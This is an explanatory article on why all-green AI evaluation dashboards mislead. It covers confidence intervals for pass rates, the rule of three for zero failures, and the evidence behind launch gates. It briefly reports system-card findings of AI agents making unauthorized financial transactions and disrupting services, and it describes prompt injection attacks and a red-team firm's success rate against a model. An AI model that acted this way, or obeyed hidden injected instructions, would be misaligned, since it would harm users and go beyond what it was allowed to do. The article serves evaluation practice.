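# Why "all green" evaluation dashboards mislead: what pass counts say about the reliability of an AI system

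## What a green dashboard reports and what a launch decision asks

Companies that build AI systems test them before release by putting them in a set of situations and checking what they do. These tests are called evaluations. The people who decide on a launch seldom have time to read the results one by one, so they look at a dashboard, a table with a row for each kind of test. Each row shows the number of passes and is coloured green if the result met the company's standard or red if it fell short. How much a page of green rows proves about whether the system works depends on arithmetic and on how people built and graded the tests, and the colours show very little about either.

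Suppose a company is deciding whether to launch a customer-service agent, an AI system that reads customers' messages, looks up their orders and can issue refunds on its own. The agent's developer wrote 40 test situations and ran the agent five times on each. It passed all 200 runs, so the dashboard shows 200/200 in green. The company will launch the agent only if it fails on at most 1% of tasks, and the agent would handle 10,000 tasks a day after launch.

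A 1% failure rate would mean 100 failed tasks a day, so the company has already accepted a fair number of errors by setting the limit at 1%. The test's 200 tasks are a fiftieth of one day's work, which the live agent would finish in just under half an hour if requests came in evenly around the clock.

Three terms are needed to interpret the 200 passes. A *scenario* is a test situation with its own starting state and request. One of the 40 scenarios might include an order database showing that a lamp arrived nine days ago, a policy that allows refunds within 30 days, and a message from a customer who says the lamp arrived broken. A *run* is one execution of the system on one scenario, graded pass or fail. Two runs on the same scenario can end differently because language models usually choose their words partly at random, and a small early difference can lead to a different action later. The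 *grader* is the program, model or person that marks a run as pass or fail. In the lamp scenario, it could be a short program that checks whether the database now holds one refund of the right amount.

The *pass count* is the number of runs that passed, which means little without the number attempted. Passes divided by runs give the *observed success rate*, here 100%, and a set of runs with no observed failure is a *clean record*. These terms all describe the test at hand. *True reliability* is the probability that the system succeeds on a task drawn from a stated population of tasks, and the *failure rate* is one minus true reliability. The population matters because an agent can handle broken lamps well but orders that arrived in three parcels badly, so its reliability depends on how often customers bring each kind of problem. People can only estimate true reliability, and the test is one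 way to do so.

The *launch gate* is the rule for deciding from test results whether to release the system. In the example, it concerns the failure rate on tasks that customers will bring after launch, but the dashboard shows the success rate observed in 200 completed runs. Many of the problems that a green dashboard can cause come from treating the observed rate as if it were the rate after launch.

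### From a run to a colour

Each run produces a long trace of messages, database lookups and any refunds. The grader reduces this trace to a pass or a fail, so the result doesn't show how severe a failure was. An agent that refunds 40 dollars when it owed 38 gets one fail, the same as an agent that sends 4,000 dollars to a stranger. The result also hides near misses, because an agent that tried to refund the wrong order, hit an error message and then corrected itself gets an ordinary pass.

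Software then adds up the passes, and the total no longer shows which scenarios they came from. Two hundred passes could come from 200 different situations or from one situation repeated 200 times. Dividing passes by runs hides the number of runs, because five out of five and 200 out of 200 are both 100%. Comparing the rate with the threshold hides the margin, so a row that barely passes is the same green as one that passes easily. If the dashboard turns green whenever the observed failure rate is at most 1%, a row with two failures in 200 runs is green, and a third failure (1.5%) turns it red.

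Here are four records that this rule would colour alike:

| Test record | Distinct scenarios | Observed success rate | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 of 200 runs pass, five per scenario | 40 | 100% | Green |
| 200 of 200 runs pass, all on the broken lamp | 1 | 100% | Green |
| 5 of 5 runs pass | 5 | 100% | Green |
| 198 of 200 runs pass; both failures pay a stranger | 40 | 99% | Green |

Few people would launch on the third record, and the fourth should prompt an investigation. A dashboard that prints the count beside the colour, as the refund agent's does, shows the number of runs and the margin, but not how many scenarios there were or how bad any failure was.

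### How developers publish their results

Companies mostly keep their evaluation dashboards private. The nearest public equivalent is the system card, a document that a developer publishes with a new model to describe the tests behind the release. System cards are far more detailed than dashboards, often running to a hundred pages or more, but their summary tables omit some of the same information that dashboards do.

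OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports results for three new models. Its main safety table covers eight categories, such as extremism, self-harm and gore. The metric, called not_unsafe, measures how well a model avoided output that OpenAI's policies forbid, and the best possible score is 1.000. The table gives scores to three decimals but doesn't include the number of conversations tested or a range of uncertainty.

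The scores are given to three decimals, but the test sets may be too small to support that precision. The extremism row contains only four different values across seven models: 1.000, 0.981, 0.962 and 0.925. A set of 53 conversations would produce these scores with zero, one, two and four failures, and no smaller set fits. The gore row fits 65 conversations in the same way. These sizes are guesses from the rounding, and OpenAI may have used larger sets that yield the same scores. But if the guess for extremism is right, a perfect 1.000 and the 0.981 of GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the new models, differ by a single conversation.

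The same card includes a test close to the refund agent's job. OpenAI tested whether models that operate a computer follow the rules about asking the user before a risky action. For financial transactions, the seven models scored between 0.98 and 1.00. Two decimals are too few for a gate set at 1%. If the score is a share of cases, 0.99 could mean anything from 98.5% to 99.5%, so a reader cannot tell whether the model passed the gate. OpenAI refers to a "safety bar" that its models must meet, but the tables don't include it. Company dashboards tend to have the opposite fault, showing the verdict without the evidence.

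The meaning of a score also depends on how hard the questions were. OpenAI calls its earlier set, the Standard evaluations, "relatively saturated", meaning that models scored so near the top that the tests could barely register further progress. It therefore added the Production Benchmarks, the source of the scores above, and built them around difficult conversations from real use in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal answers. OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. A gore score of 0.708 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three models, therefore does not mean that the model mishandles 29% of ordinary conversations about gore. For ordinary traffic, OpenAI makes a separate estimate by having the new model answer past conversations again. High scores need the same caution, because a developer can raise or lower a pass rate substantially by choosing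 easier or harder cases, without changing the model.

Scores on one test, called Connectors, show how a test becomes saturated. It tests models against known prompt injection attacks, in which somebody hides instructions in material the model will read, such as an email or a web page, in the hope that the model will obey them. The online edition of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports scores of 0.649 for GPT-5.1, 0.971 for GPT-5.2, 0.998 for GPT-5.4, and 1.000 for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Two months later, OpenAI retired the test as saturated in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

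The September card also has results from Gray Swan, an outside firm that attacks AI systems to test them. Using 1,810 attacks picked from its own contests, Gray Swan estimated a 27.0% success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol, the model with the perfect score on Connectors, when the attacker had 15 attempts per scenario. The results do not contradict each other, because the tests differ in almost every respect and the repeated attempts alone make Gray Swan's much harsher. But in July, a dashboard row labelled "prompt injection" would have been green if it were based on Connectors and probably red if it were based on Gray Swan's test.

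Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, also from July, reports more about uncertainty. Its main figure is the harmless response rate, the share of harmful requests that the model responded to without helping to bring about the harm. The overall rate was 96.34% (± 0.16%) without product instructions and 98.54% (± 0.14%) with the standing instructions used on Anthropic's consumer site. The requests cover 16 policy areas in seven languages. An overall rate doesn't show which areas had the most failures, but Anthropic says in the text that responses about illegal substances and disordered eating accounted for most of the shortfall against its other recent models.

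The ± is an improvement on a bare score, but Anthropic does not print the number of requests beside it or explain in the caption what it measures. It could be one standard error, a common measure of how far a result typically varies by chance, or a 95% confidence interval, which is about twice as wide on each side. A margin of 0.16 points implies roughly 14,000 independent requests if it is one standard error, and roughly 53,000 if it is a 95% confidence interval.

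The ± is also missing where a launch committee would most want it. For harmful requests about child safety, the card lists Claude Opus 5 at 100.00% with no ±, while Claude Sonnet 5, a sister model, has 99.95% (± 0.05%). Anthropic says that the model saturated this test. When a simulated user instead spent a whole conversation steering the model towards harm, Opus 5 without product instructions behaved appropriately in 86% (± 4%) of conversations. Someone who saw only the 100.00% score would have no reason to expect this result.

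Formats also vary within a single document. OpenAI's September card for GPT-6 Astra gives 95% confidence intervals for a fixed set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. For a set of simulated office tasks, it gives only percentages, not the number of tasks. GPT-6 Astra made unauthorized transactions in 6.8% of the relevant tests, and in 4.3% once it had a written policy on when to ask for approval. Several other rates were 0.0%, including the rate of service disruption without the policy, which was 0.3% with it. Chance seems a likelier explanation for that increase than a policy meant to make the model more careful, but nobody outside OpenAI can check without the number of tasks. The model may also cause disruptions without the policy, but too rarely for any to have appeared in those tests.

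In one test, GPT-6 Astra never attacked either of two decoy targets that the testers had planted, but OpenAI writes that this result does not establish that the model would respect every boundary in real settings. It expanded on these limitations in an update six days after the launch. OpenAI's shorter *Safety overview* (2026) summarises the launch in seven points and describes the model as "stronger at respecting safety and security boundaries". Its only test figures are a count of more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks and the finding that serious misbehaviour drew roughly half as many flags as before. It omits the caution about the decoy result. Qualifications like this are easy to drop from a summary because the headline still reads well without them.

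### What the 200 passes leave open

The person looking at the refund agent's dashboard knows more than a reader of these cards, because she knows there were 200 runs and can find out that they came from 40 scenarios. She still can't tell from the dashboard what the agent's failure rate is, and the gate is about that rate. An agent that fails on one task in a hundred will sometimes complete 200 runs without failing, and so will an agent that is somewhat worse. Because of this sampling error, she doesn't know how much worse this agent could be and still have produced the same clean record, and that would be true even if the test were otherwise perfect.

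The 200 runs also consisted of five runs of each scenario. An agent that handles the broken lamp correctly once will probably do so again, so it is unclear how many separate pieces of evidence the runs contain. Whoever chose the 40 scenarios may have dropped a few awkward ones, or rewritten the agent's instructions after each failure and tested again until everything passed. The grader needs checking too, because it might not have noticed a refund of the right amount to the wrong customer.

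Even with a fair sample and a flawless grader, the results would cover only the kind of task the developer thought to write down. Customers will send 10,000 tasks a day. Some messages will omit the order number, combine two complaints or contradict the database, and some customers will try to get money the company does not owe them.

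## Turning a pass count into a rate with a confidence interval

A dashboard shows 100% whether a system passed 20 runs out of 20, 200 out of 200 or 2,000 out of 2,000. The number of runs matters because a mediocre system can pass a short test but will almost never pass a long one. An agent that fails on one task in ten has about a 12% chance of passing 20 runs in a row and less than a one-in-a-billion chance of passing 200.

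These figures come from the binomial model, the standard description of repeated pass-or-fail trials. The model assumes that every run has the same probability of passing, written p, and that runs are independent, so that the result of one run doesn't change the odds for the next. Here p is the agent's true reliability. The chance of exactly x passes in n runs is

P(x passes) = C(n, x) · pˣ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ

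where C(n, x) is the number of different orders in which x passes and n − x failures can occur. If every run passes, there is only one possible order and no failures to account for, so the chance is simply pⁿ. The table shows the chance of a clean record for three levels of true reliability.

| True reliability | 20 of 20 | 200 of 200 | 2,000 of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | Under 1 in a billion | Practically zero |
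| 99% | 82% | 13% | About 2 in a billion |
| 99.9% | 98% | 82% | 14% |

Passing 20 out of 20 runs is modest evidence against a reliability of 90%, and it barely helps distinguish 99% from 99.9%. Passing 2,000 out of 2,000 practically rules out a reliability of 99%.

All the calculations in this section treat runs as independent. The refund agent's 200 runs are not independent, because they consist of 40 scenarios run five times each, so the intervals below are probably too narrow.

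### Four ways to compute the interval

The table gives the chance of a particular record when the reliability is known, but a launch committee has the record and wants to know the reliability. A confidence interval gives the range of reliabilities reasonably compatible with the record. A 95% method produces intervals that contain the true reliability in 95% of repeated samples. Several methods do this, and their intervals differ most when the observed pass rate is close to 100%.

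In the formulas below, p̂ is the observed success rate and z is 1.96, because 95% of a normal distribution (the bell curve) lies within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean. All the intervals are two-sided, with a 2.5% chance of error at each end.

Most textbooks teach the normal approximation, or Wald interval. It assumes that observed rates vary around the true rate in a bell curve, and it estimates the width of that curve from the observed rate:

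p̂ ± z · √(p̂(1 − p̂) / n)

The square root is the standard error. When a system passes 20 of 20 runs, p̂ is 1, so 1 − p̂ is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. A single passing run would give the same interval. This problem comes up in real evaluations. *LatentMD* (2026), a benchmark of formatting failures in language model output, gives the example of 180 out of 180, for which the Wald interval is 100% to 100% and the Wilson interval is 97.9% to 100%.

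The Wilson interval also uses a bell curve, but it takes the width from each candidate value of p instead of from the observed rate. A candidate belongs in the interval if the observed rate lies within 1.96 of that candidate's own standard errors. Solving for the two most extreme candidates gives

( p̂ + z²/2n ± z · √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / (1 + z²/n)

When every run passes, the upper limit is 100% and the lower limit simplifies to n/(n + z²). For 20 passes in 20 runs, the lower limit is 20/23.84, or 83.9%. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) explains the centre of the interval as the result of adding about four imaginary observations to the real ones, half successes and half failures. These added observations keep the interval from collapsing to a single point.

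The Clopper-Pearson interval, often called exact, uses the binomial probabilities directly, without a bell curve. Its limits are the values of p that satisfy

P(x or more passes, if p is the lower limit) = 0.025

P(x or fewer passes, if p is the upper limit) = 0.025

If a system passes 20 of 20 tests, the lower limit of the 95% confidence interval is the reliability p at which it would have a 2.5% chance of passing all 20. Solving p²⁰ = 0.025 gives p = 83.2%. The upper limit is 100%.

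The last method is Bayesian. It starts with a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each value of p was before the test, and updates it with the results to get a posterior. A uniform prior gives equal weight to every value from 0% to 100%. The posterior is then a Beta distribution, a type of curve over the values from 0 to 1:

p ~ Beta(1 + x, 1 + n − x)

The interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of this curve. For 20 of 20, the curve is Beta(21, 1) and the interval is 83.9% to 99.9%. The most plausible single value is 100%, and the interval excludes it only because the method cuts 2.5% of the probability from each end. Cutting the whole 5% from the bottom instead would give 86.7% to 100%.

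| Method | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 200 of 200 | 2,000 of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 100% to 100% | 85.4% to 104.6% | 100% to 100% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 83.9% to 100% | 76.4% to 99.1% | 98.1% to 100% | 99.8% to 100% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 83.2% to 100% | 75.1% to 99.9% | 98.2% to 100% | 99.8% to 100% |
| Beta, uniform prior | 83.9% to 99.9% | 76.2% to 98.8% | 98.2% to 99.99% | 99.8% to 99.999% |

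A single failure in 20 runs lowers the observed rate by 5 points, but it lowers the bottom of the Wilson, Clopper-Pearson and Beta intervals by about 8 points. The Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals also no longer include 100%, which is correct because a system that has failed once is not perfectly reliable. The Wald interval has zero width when there are no failures, and after one failure it extends to an impossible 104.6%. Its lower limit after one failure (85.4%) is higher than Wilson's lower limit after none (83.9%).

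For the refund agent, the Wilson interval of 98.1% to 100% includes failure rates of up to 1.9%, nearly twice what the launch gate allows. A one-sided upper limit on the failure rate suits a committee that worries only about too many failures. It is somewhat lower than 1.9%, and the rule of three approximates it well with one division.

If every run passes, ten times as many runs bring the lower limit of the interval about ten times closer to 100%. Once some runs fail, the interval narrows more slowly, roughly with the square root of the number of runs. Anglin calculates that for a system with a true pass rate of 70%, a 95% interval of ±5 points takes 320 observations and one of ±2.5 points takes 1,288.

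### How often the intervals contain the truth

A method's coverage is the share of repeated samples in which its interval contains the true value. Researchers can measure it by choosing a true reliability, simulating many test results from it, computing an interval for each, and finding the share of intervals that contain the chosen value. For a 95% confidence interval, that share should be about 95%.

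Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, ran such a simulation for tests of language models. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal approximation for large samples.) They drew 100 values of true accuracy uniformly at random between 0% and 100%. For each value, they generated 200 artificial tests at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). The nominal 95% Wald intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time at 100 questions, and less often on smaller tests. Wilson and Bayesian intervals contained it close to 95% of the time at every size.

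These results probably understate the problem for a launch decision. Only about a tenth of the simulated models had a true accuracy above 90%, the range that matters to a launch committee and where the Wald interval does badly. The setup also favoured the Bayesian intervals, because their uniform prior matched the distribution that generated the true accuracies. When Bowyer and colleagues tested cases where the two didn't match, Bayesian coverage was generally still at least as good as that of the normal approximation.

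Arawjo (2026) tested harder conditions in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*. He simulated pass-or-fail tests with up to 100 items at 12 fixed pass rates from 2% to 98%, seven of them within 10 points of 0% or 100%. He reported each method's average coverage and its coverage at its worst combination of pass rate and test size. The Jeffreys interval in the table is a Bayesian interval like the Beta one above, but its prior gives more weight to values near 0% and 100%. The bootstrap draws many new samples from the observed results, with replacement, and builds an interval from the spread of their averages.

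| Method | Average coverage | Worst-case coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 82.5% | 16.6% | 18.3 points |
| Wald | 82.6% | 16.6% | 18.2 points |
| Wilson | 95.3% | 90.8% | 20.9 points |
| Jeffreys | 95.6% | 89.0% | 20.2 points |
| Clopper-Pearson | 97.6% | 95.0% | 23.0 points |

The bootstrap and the Wald interval probably share their worst case because both produce an interval of 100% to 100% when every run passes. The bootstrap does this because it has no failures to draw, so every resample is also 100%. A system with 98% reliability passes 10 runs out of 10 about 82% of the time, and each time both intervals miss the true rate. More runs improve coverage slowly. The Wald interval's average coverage was 69.1% at 15 items and 91.3% at 100. The pattern was milder when Arawjo drew small samples from real benchmark results, where coverage averaged 90.6% for the Wald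 interval and 95.8% for Wilson.

Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval for pass-or-fail results. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either Wilson or a Bayesian interval, and consider Clopper-Pearson too wide. Clopper-Pearson may still suit a decision about whether to launch, because it guarantees coverage of at least 95% whatever the true reliability. In Arawjo's simulations, it was only about a tenth wider than Wilson. A company that loses more by launching a bad agent than by running extra tests might reasonably accept the wider interval.

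The Wald interval can be unreliable even in a large test if failures are rare. In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) calculated its coverage for a true rate of 0.5%, which could be the failure rate of a good agent. Coverage rises to 94.5% at 591 runs, then falls to 79.2% at 592. The fall comes from tests with exactly one failure, which make up about 15% of all tests of that size. With one failure in 591 runs, the Wald interval ends at 0.501% and includes the true rate, but with one in 592 it ends just under 0.5% and excludes it. Textbooks often permit the Wald interval when the expected numbers of passes and failures are both at least five, but Brown and colleagues proved that coverage under this rule can drop to 87.5% or lower, however large the test.

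The normal approximation works well with thousands of items and a rate well away from 0% and 100%. For 1,800 passes out of 2,000, the Wald interval is 88.7% to 91.3% and the Wilson interval is 88.6% to 91.2%, a difference too small to matter in practice. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) recommends the approximation for evaluations with hundreds or thousands of questions, and Bowyer and colleagues do not object to it for evaluations with thousands. But for 1,998 passes out of 2,000, the Wald interval again extends past 100%. Common statistical software computes the Wilson interval in one line, so there is little reason to check whether the approximation is adequate.

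### Misreadings of rates and intervals

The simplest mistake is to treat the observed pass rate as the true rate. If two teams each tested the same 99% reliable agent on 20 runs, one could easily report 100% and the other 95% by chance. Anthropic describes test questions as a draw from an unseen "question universe" and argues that evaluators should want to know the average score over that universe.

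Readers also mistake a standard error for a 95% interval. An agent that passes 180 of 200 runs has a standard error of 2.1 points, so a chart might show 90% with a bar from 87.9% to 92.1%. A bar like this contains the true pass rate only about 68% of the time. Arawjo's *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* (2026) criticises AI developers for plotting standard errors, often without labelling them. The only report he found with labelled 95% intervals came from METR, an organisation that measures the capabilities of AI systems. The usual formula gives a standard error of zero for a perfect score, which may be why Anthropic printed no ± beside the 100.00% on child safety in its system card for Claude Opus 5.

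The 95% in a 95% confidence interval describes how often the method captures the true value over many tests. Reading it as the chance that a particular interval contains the true value is a subtler mistake, and a very common one. Any one interval either contains the true value or doesn't, as Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) point out in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviews about 12 studies of how people interpret confidence intervals, with more than 5,700 participants. In one, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six false statements about an interval, and only about 2% rejected all six. More experienced participants did no better. Some researchers have criticised the questionnaire's wording, but other studies found similar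 confusion.

The distinction matters when a company already knows something about the system, although Arawjo calls it largely irrelevant for practical decisions. Suppose a company has built 100 agents, of which 90 were 80% reliable and 10 were 99% reliable. A new agent from the same process passes 20 runs out of 20. The 95% Wilson interval starts at 83.9%, which excludes 80%. But if all 100 earlier agents had taken this test, about one of the 90 weak agents and eight of the 10 strong ones would have passed every run. Roughly 11% of the agents that passed every run would therefore be weak, so the chance that the interval contains the new agent's reliability is about 89%, not 95%.

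A Bayesian interval does justify a statement about probability, provided that the reader accepts the prior. Under the uniform prior, 200 passes out of 200 give an 87% probability that true reliability is at least 99%, which directly answers the committee's question. But the answer depends on the prior, even among priors that statisticians consider neutral. With the Jeffreys prior, the same 200 passes give a probability of more than 95%. A committee that wanted to be 95% sure would therefore launch the agent under the Jeffreys prior but not under the uniform one.

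A prior based on knowledge of earlier systems can narrow the interval, but Bowyer and colleagues warn that this knowledge is usually missing or unreliable, and that a poorly chosen prior biases the result. The prior loses influence as results accumulate, but most slowly when there are few failures. Anyone who reports a Bayesian interval for a system with no recorded failures should therefore also state the prior.

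The chance that the next test's result will fall inside the current interval is lower than the 95% people expect, because that result has its own sampling error. For two independent tests of equal precision, Greenland and colleagues put it at 83% under ideal conditions. If a company repeats a test and gets a rate just outside the earlier interval, that alone doesn't show that the agent has changed.

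All these intervals account only for sampling error, the luck of which tasks and random choices ended up in the test. They do not widen if the test tasks are easier than the real ones or if the grader makes mistakes. Suppose the refund agent sends 3% of its refunds to the wrong customer but gets everything else right, and the grader checks only the amount. After 2,000 runs, the dashboard would show 2,000 passes and a Wilson interval of 99.8% to 100%, while the agent's true reliability would be 97%.

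## Working out what zero failures can support

The launch gate depends only on how high the refund agent's failure rate could be. If the agent has no recorded failures, a short calculation gives the answer.

In this section, p stands for the agent's failure rate, not its reliability, so the chance of passing n independent runs in a row is now

(1 − p)ⁿ

An agent that fails on 0.5% of tasks has a 37% chance of passing all 200 runs. At a failure rate of 1% the chance is 13%, and at 2% it is under 2%. The upper limit is the failure rate at which the chance has dropped to 5%:

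(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 200 runs with no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 1.49%. An agent with any higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing all 200.

The upper limit is easy to estimate without a calculator. When p is small, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−np), and e^(−3) is almost exactly 5%, so np must be about 3 and the upper limit is about 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained this *rule of three* to doctors in 1983, in "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" For the refund agent, it gives 3/200, or 1.5%. The estimate is always slightly too high, but the error matters only in small tests. For 20 clean runs, the rule gives 15%, while the exact limit is 13.9%.

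Surgeons needed the rule because many of them were reporting operations without a single death or complication. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) applied it to well-known published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. None of the series included an injury to a major blood vessel that led to death or the loss of a limb. The upper limits still ranged from 0.4% to 12%, the limit the rule gives for a series of 25 patients. Eypasch and colleagues thought it premature or even irresponsible to recommend an operation as the method of choice based on one such series. They also pointed out that a small series has a high limit because it contains little information, not because the operation is more dangerous. Similarly, a dashboard row with five passes out of five has an upper limit of 45% on its failure rate,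 though the system behind it may be excellent.

Statistical software may report 1.83% for the refund agent instead of 1.49% because it uses a two-sided 95% interval, for which the right-hand side of the equation is 0.025 instead of 0.05 and the shortcut becomes 3.7/n. A one-sided limit assigns the whole 5% to the risk that the failure rate is higher than the limit, which is the risk that matters for the gate. Either is legitimate if the company chooses it before seeing the results, but comparing one agent's one-sided limit with another's two-sided limit favors the first, because a one-sided limit is about a fifth lower for the same results.

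The rule also needs an exact zero and a known number of runs. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) reviews how AI developers publish results at or near zero, and warns that a reported 0% without a denominator or a rounding convention may not be an exact zero. Two failures in 500 runs round to 0%, but their upper limit is about 1.25%, twice the 0.6% for an exact zero. The denominators also counted different things, since one developer's result came from repeated attempts at a single task and another's counted tasks on which the model had 30 attempts each. Neither is a count of independent runs that a reader could put into the formula.

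### How many clean runs a claim needs

The refund agent has not met the 1% gate, because the upper limit on its failure rate is 1.49% even if all 200 runs were independent. The record is consistent with anywhere from 0 to 149 failed tasks a day, and the company has agreed to accept at most 100.

Solving the same equation for n gives the number of clean runs that a claim requires:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

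| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Time for the live agent to handle as many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 43 minutes |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 7 hours |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 3 days |

The company needed 99 more clean runs to support its claim. Claiming a failure rate ten times lower requires ten times as many clean runs, which is practical for a customer-service agent but soon becomes impossible for systems that must fail much less often.

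Insisting on zero failures is harsh, since even an agent that fails on only 0.5% of tasks would usually fail at least once in 299 runs. A company can allow some failures if it runs a longer test. To allow one, it needs enough runs that an agent with a 1% failure rate would have at most a 5% chance of failing no more than once:

(1 − p)ⁿ + n · p · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

For p = 1%, this takes 473 runs. Allowing two failures takes 628.

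The company has to choose one of these plans in advance. Suppose it runs 299 tests, sees one failure, and only then decides to extend to 473 tests and allow one failure. An agent with a 1% failure rate now has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%.

### When a clean record is strong evidence

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applied this arithmetic to tests in which people try to provoke an AI model into harmful output. One widely used public test, AdvBench, has 520 prompts. If a model produces nothing harmful on any of them, the upper limit on its rate of harmful output is 0.57%, or about one in 174. A model with a true rate of 0.1% would still pass all 520 prompts 59.4% of the time. The largest of the eight test sets Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, and the same model would pass all of them 12.2% of the time.

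Kaur also concludes that a clean record is strong evidence against any failure rate high enough that the test would probably have revealed it. A model that produces harmful output on 1% of prompts has only a 0.5% chance of producing none across 520 prompts. Seven of the eight test sets had enough prompts for a clean record to rule out a 1% rate. Kaur therefore rejects the view that safety benchmarks are nearly worthless, and argues that developers should state which failure rates a given test can rule out.

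Kaur measures the strength of a result with a *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. Suppose a model's true failure rate is either 1% or 0.5%. The probability of zero failures on 520 prompts is 0.54% if the rate is 1% and 7.4% if it is 0.5%, so the result is about 14 times as likely at the lower rate. Someone who considered the two rates equally likely beforehand should now be 93% sure of the lower one. Kaur converts these ratios to bits, where each bit doubles the odds, so a factor of 14 is 3.8 bits.

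Exactly one failure in 520 prompts has a probability of 2.8% if the failure rate is 1% and 19% if it is 0.5%. A single failure therefore favors the lower rate by a factor of about seven, or 2.8 bits, because a model would average about five failures at the 1% rate and between two and three at the 0.5% rate. A clean record also favors the lower rate, and more strongly.

The table gives Kaur's results for 520 prompts, rounded, with the direction of the evidence added.

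| Rates compared | Clean record | Exactly one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or 0.5% | 3.8 bits for the lower rate | 2.8 bits for the lower rate |
| 0.5% or 0.25% | 1.9 bits for the lower rate | 0.9 bits for the lower rate |
| 0.1% or 0.05% | 0.4 bits for the lower rate | 0.6 bits for the higher rate |
| 0.01% or 0.005% | 0.04 bits for the lower rate | 0.96 bits for the higher rate |

When failures are rare, a clean record is likely under either rate, so it hardly changes the odds, while one failure nearly doubles the odds of the higher rate. With 520 prompts, the two results are equally informative when the higher rate is about 0.13%. With 100,000 prompts, that rate falls to about 0.0007%, so a clean record on a longer test is useful evidence about much rarer failures.

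If the refund agent's 200 runs are independent, a clean result on all of them is 2.7 times as likely at a failure rate of 0.5% as at 1%, and 21 times as likely at 0.5% as at 2%. The result is therefore good evidence against an agent that fails twice as often as the gate allows, but weak evidence against one whose failure rate is just above the gate's limit.

The amount of evidence needed depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur calculates that if launching an unsafe model is a hundred times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the two hypotheses start out equally likely, the evidence should favour the safe hypothesis by a factor of 100 before launch. That takes 915 runs without a failure to favour a failure rate of 0.5% over 1%, and 92,097 to favour 0.005% over 0.01%.

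A better test can reduce these numbers. Kaur gives an example, with invented figures, of skilled attackers who succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If they fail against a new model, that one result is as informative as about 4,400 clean prompts from an ordinary test used to distinguish a 0.1% failure rate from a 0.05% one. If the attackers also succeed against 85% of safe models, their failure is much weaker evidence that the new model is safe. Interpreting the result therefore requires knowing their success rate against safe models, which is hard to measure because somebody must first know which models are safe.

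### What prior knowledge adds

Likelihood ratios change the odds that somebody started with, so the conclusion depends on what was known before the test. Under the uniform prior, the average failure rate after n clean runs is

1 / (n + 2)

This is also the probability that the next task will fail. For the refund agent it is 1/202, or 0.5%, which is well inside the gate. The upper limit of 1.49% is three times as high because it is the highest failure rate the agent could plausibly have, while 0.5% is an average over all the possible rates.

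With no runs, the formula gives 1/2. Someone who really held the uniform prior would expect an untested agent to fail half its tasks, and few developers would bother to test an agent they expected to be that bad. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, object to the supposedly neutral priors on these grounds. They also criticise such priors for giving different results when there are no failures, as the uniform and Jeffreys priors did for the refund agent.

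Winkler and colleagues recommend a prior based on real knowledge, using an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Radiologists know that an old contrast agent, a substance that makes tissue show up on scans, causes a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients. A new one has caused none in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8%, and by that limit the new agent could be twelve times as dangerous as the old one. Winkler and colleagues instead start from an expected risk of 0.15% and a 95% chance that the risk is below 0.75%. After the 167 patients without a reaction, there is a 95% chance that the risk is below 0.11%.

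That is a large improvement to get from data on 167 patients, and much of it comes from the shape of the prior. Winkler and colleagues fitted a Beta curve to those two judgements. Before any patient has received the new agent, that curve also implies about an even chance that the risk is below two in a billion. A radiologist could sincerely make both judgements without believing anything like that.

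Their case against relying on the upper limit alone is stronger. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.023% for the test's false-positive rate. Using that limit as the actual rate gives a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder. With a prior based on medical experts' advice, the chance was 5.3%, nearly three times as high. A high estimate of the false-positive rate is cautious when judging the test, but it lowers the estimated chance that a baby who tests positive is ill. An upper limit is suitable for a gate, but anyone who uses it in a further calculation needs to check that the result is still cautious.

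Quigley, Revie and Dawson (2013), in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, also consider the rule of three too pessimistic for comparing treatments, and propose 2/(5n) as a best estimate of the risk after zero events in n cases. In one of their examples, a hospital changed its treatment of sepsis and then had no preventable deaths among 50 patients, when the national rate was 1%. Their formula gives 0.8%, which they read as an improvement. But a hospital whose rate was still 1% would have had a 60% chance of no such deaths among 50 patients. If the refund company used this formula for its gate, 40 runs without a failure would be enough to pass.

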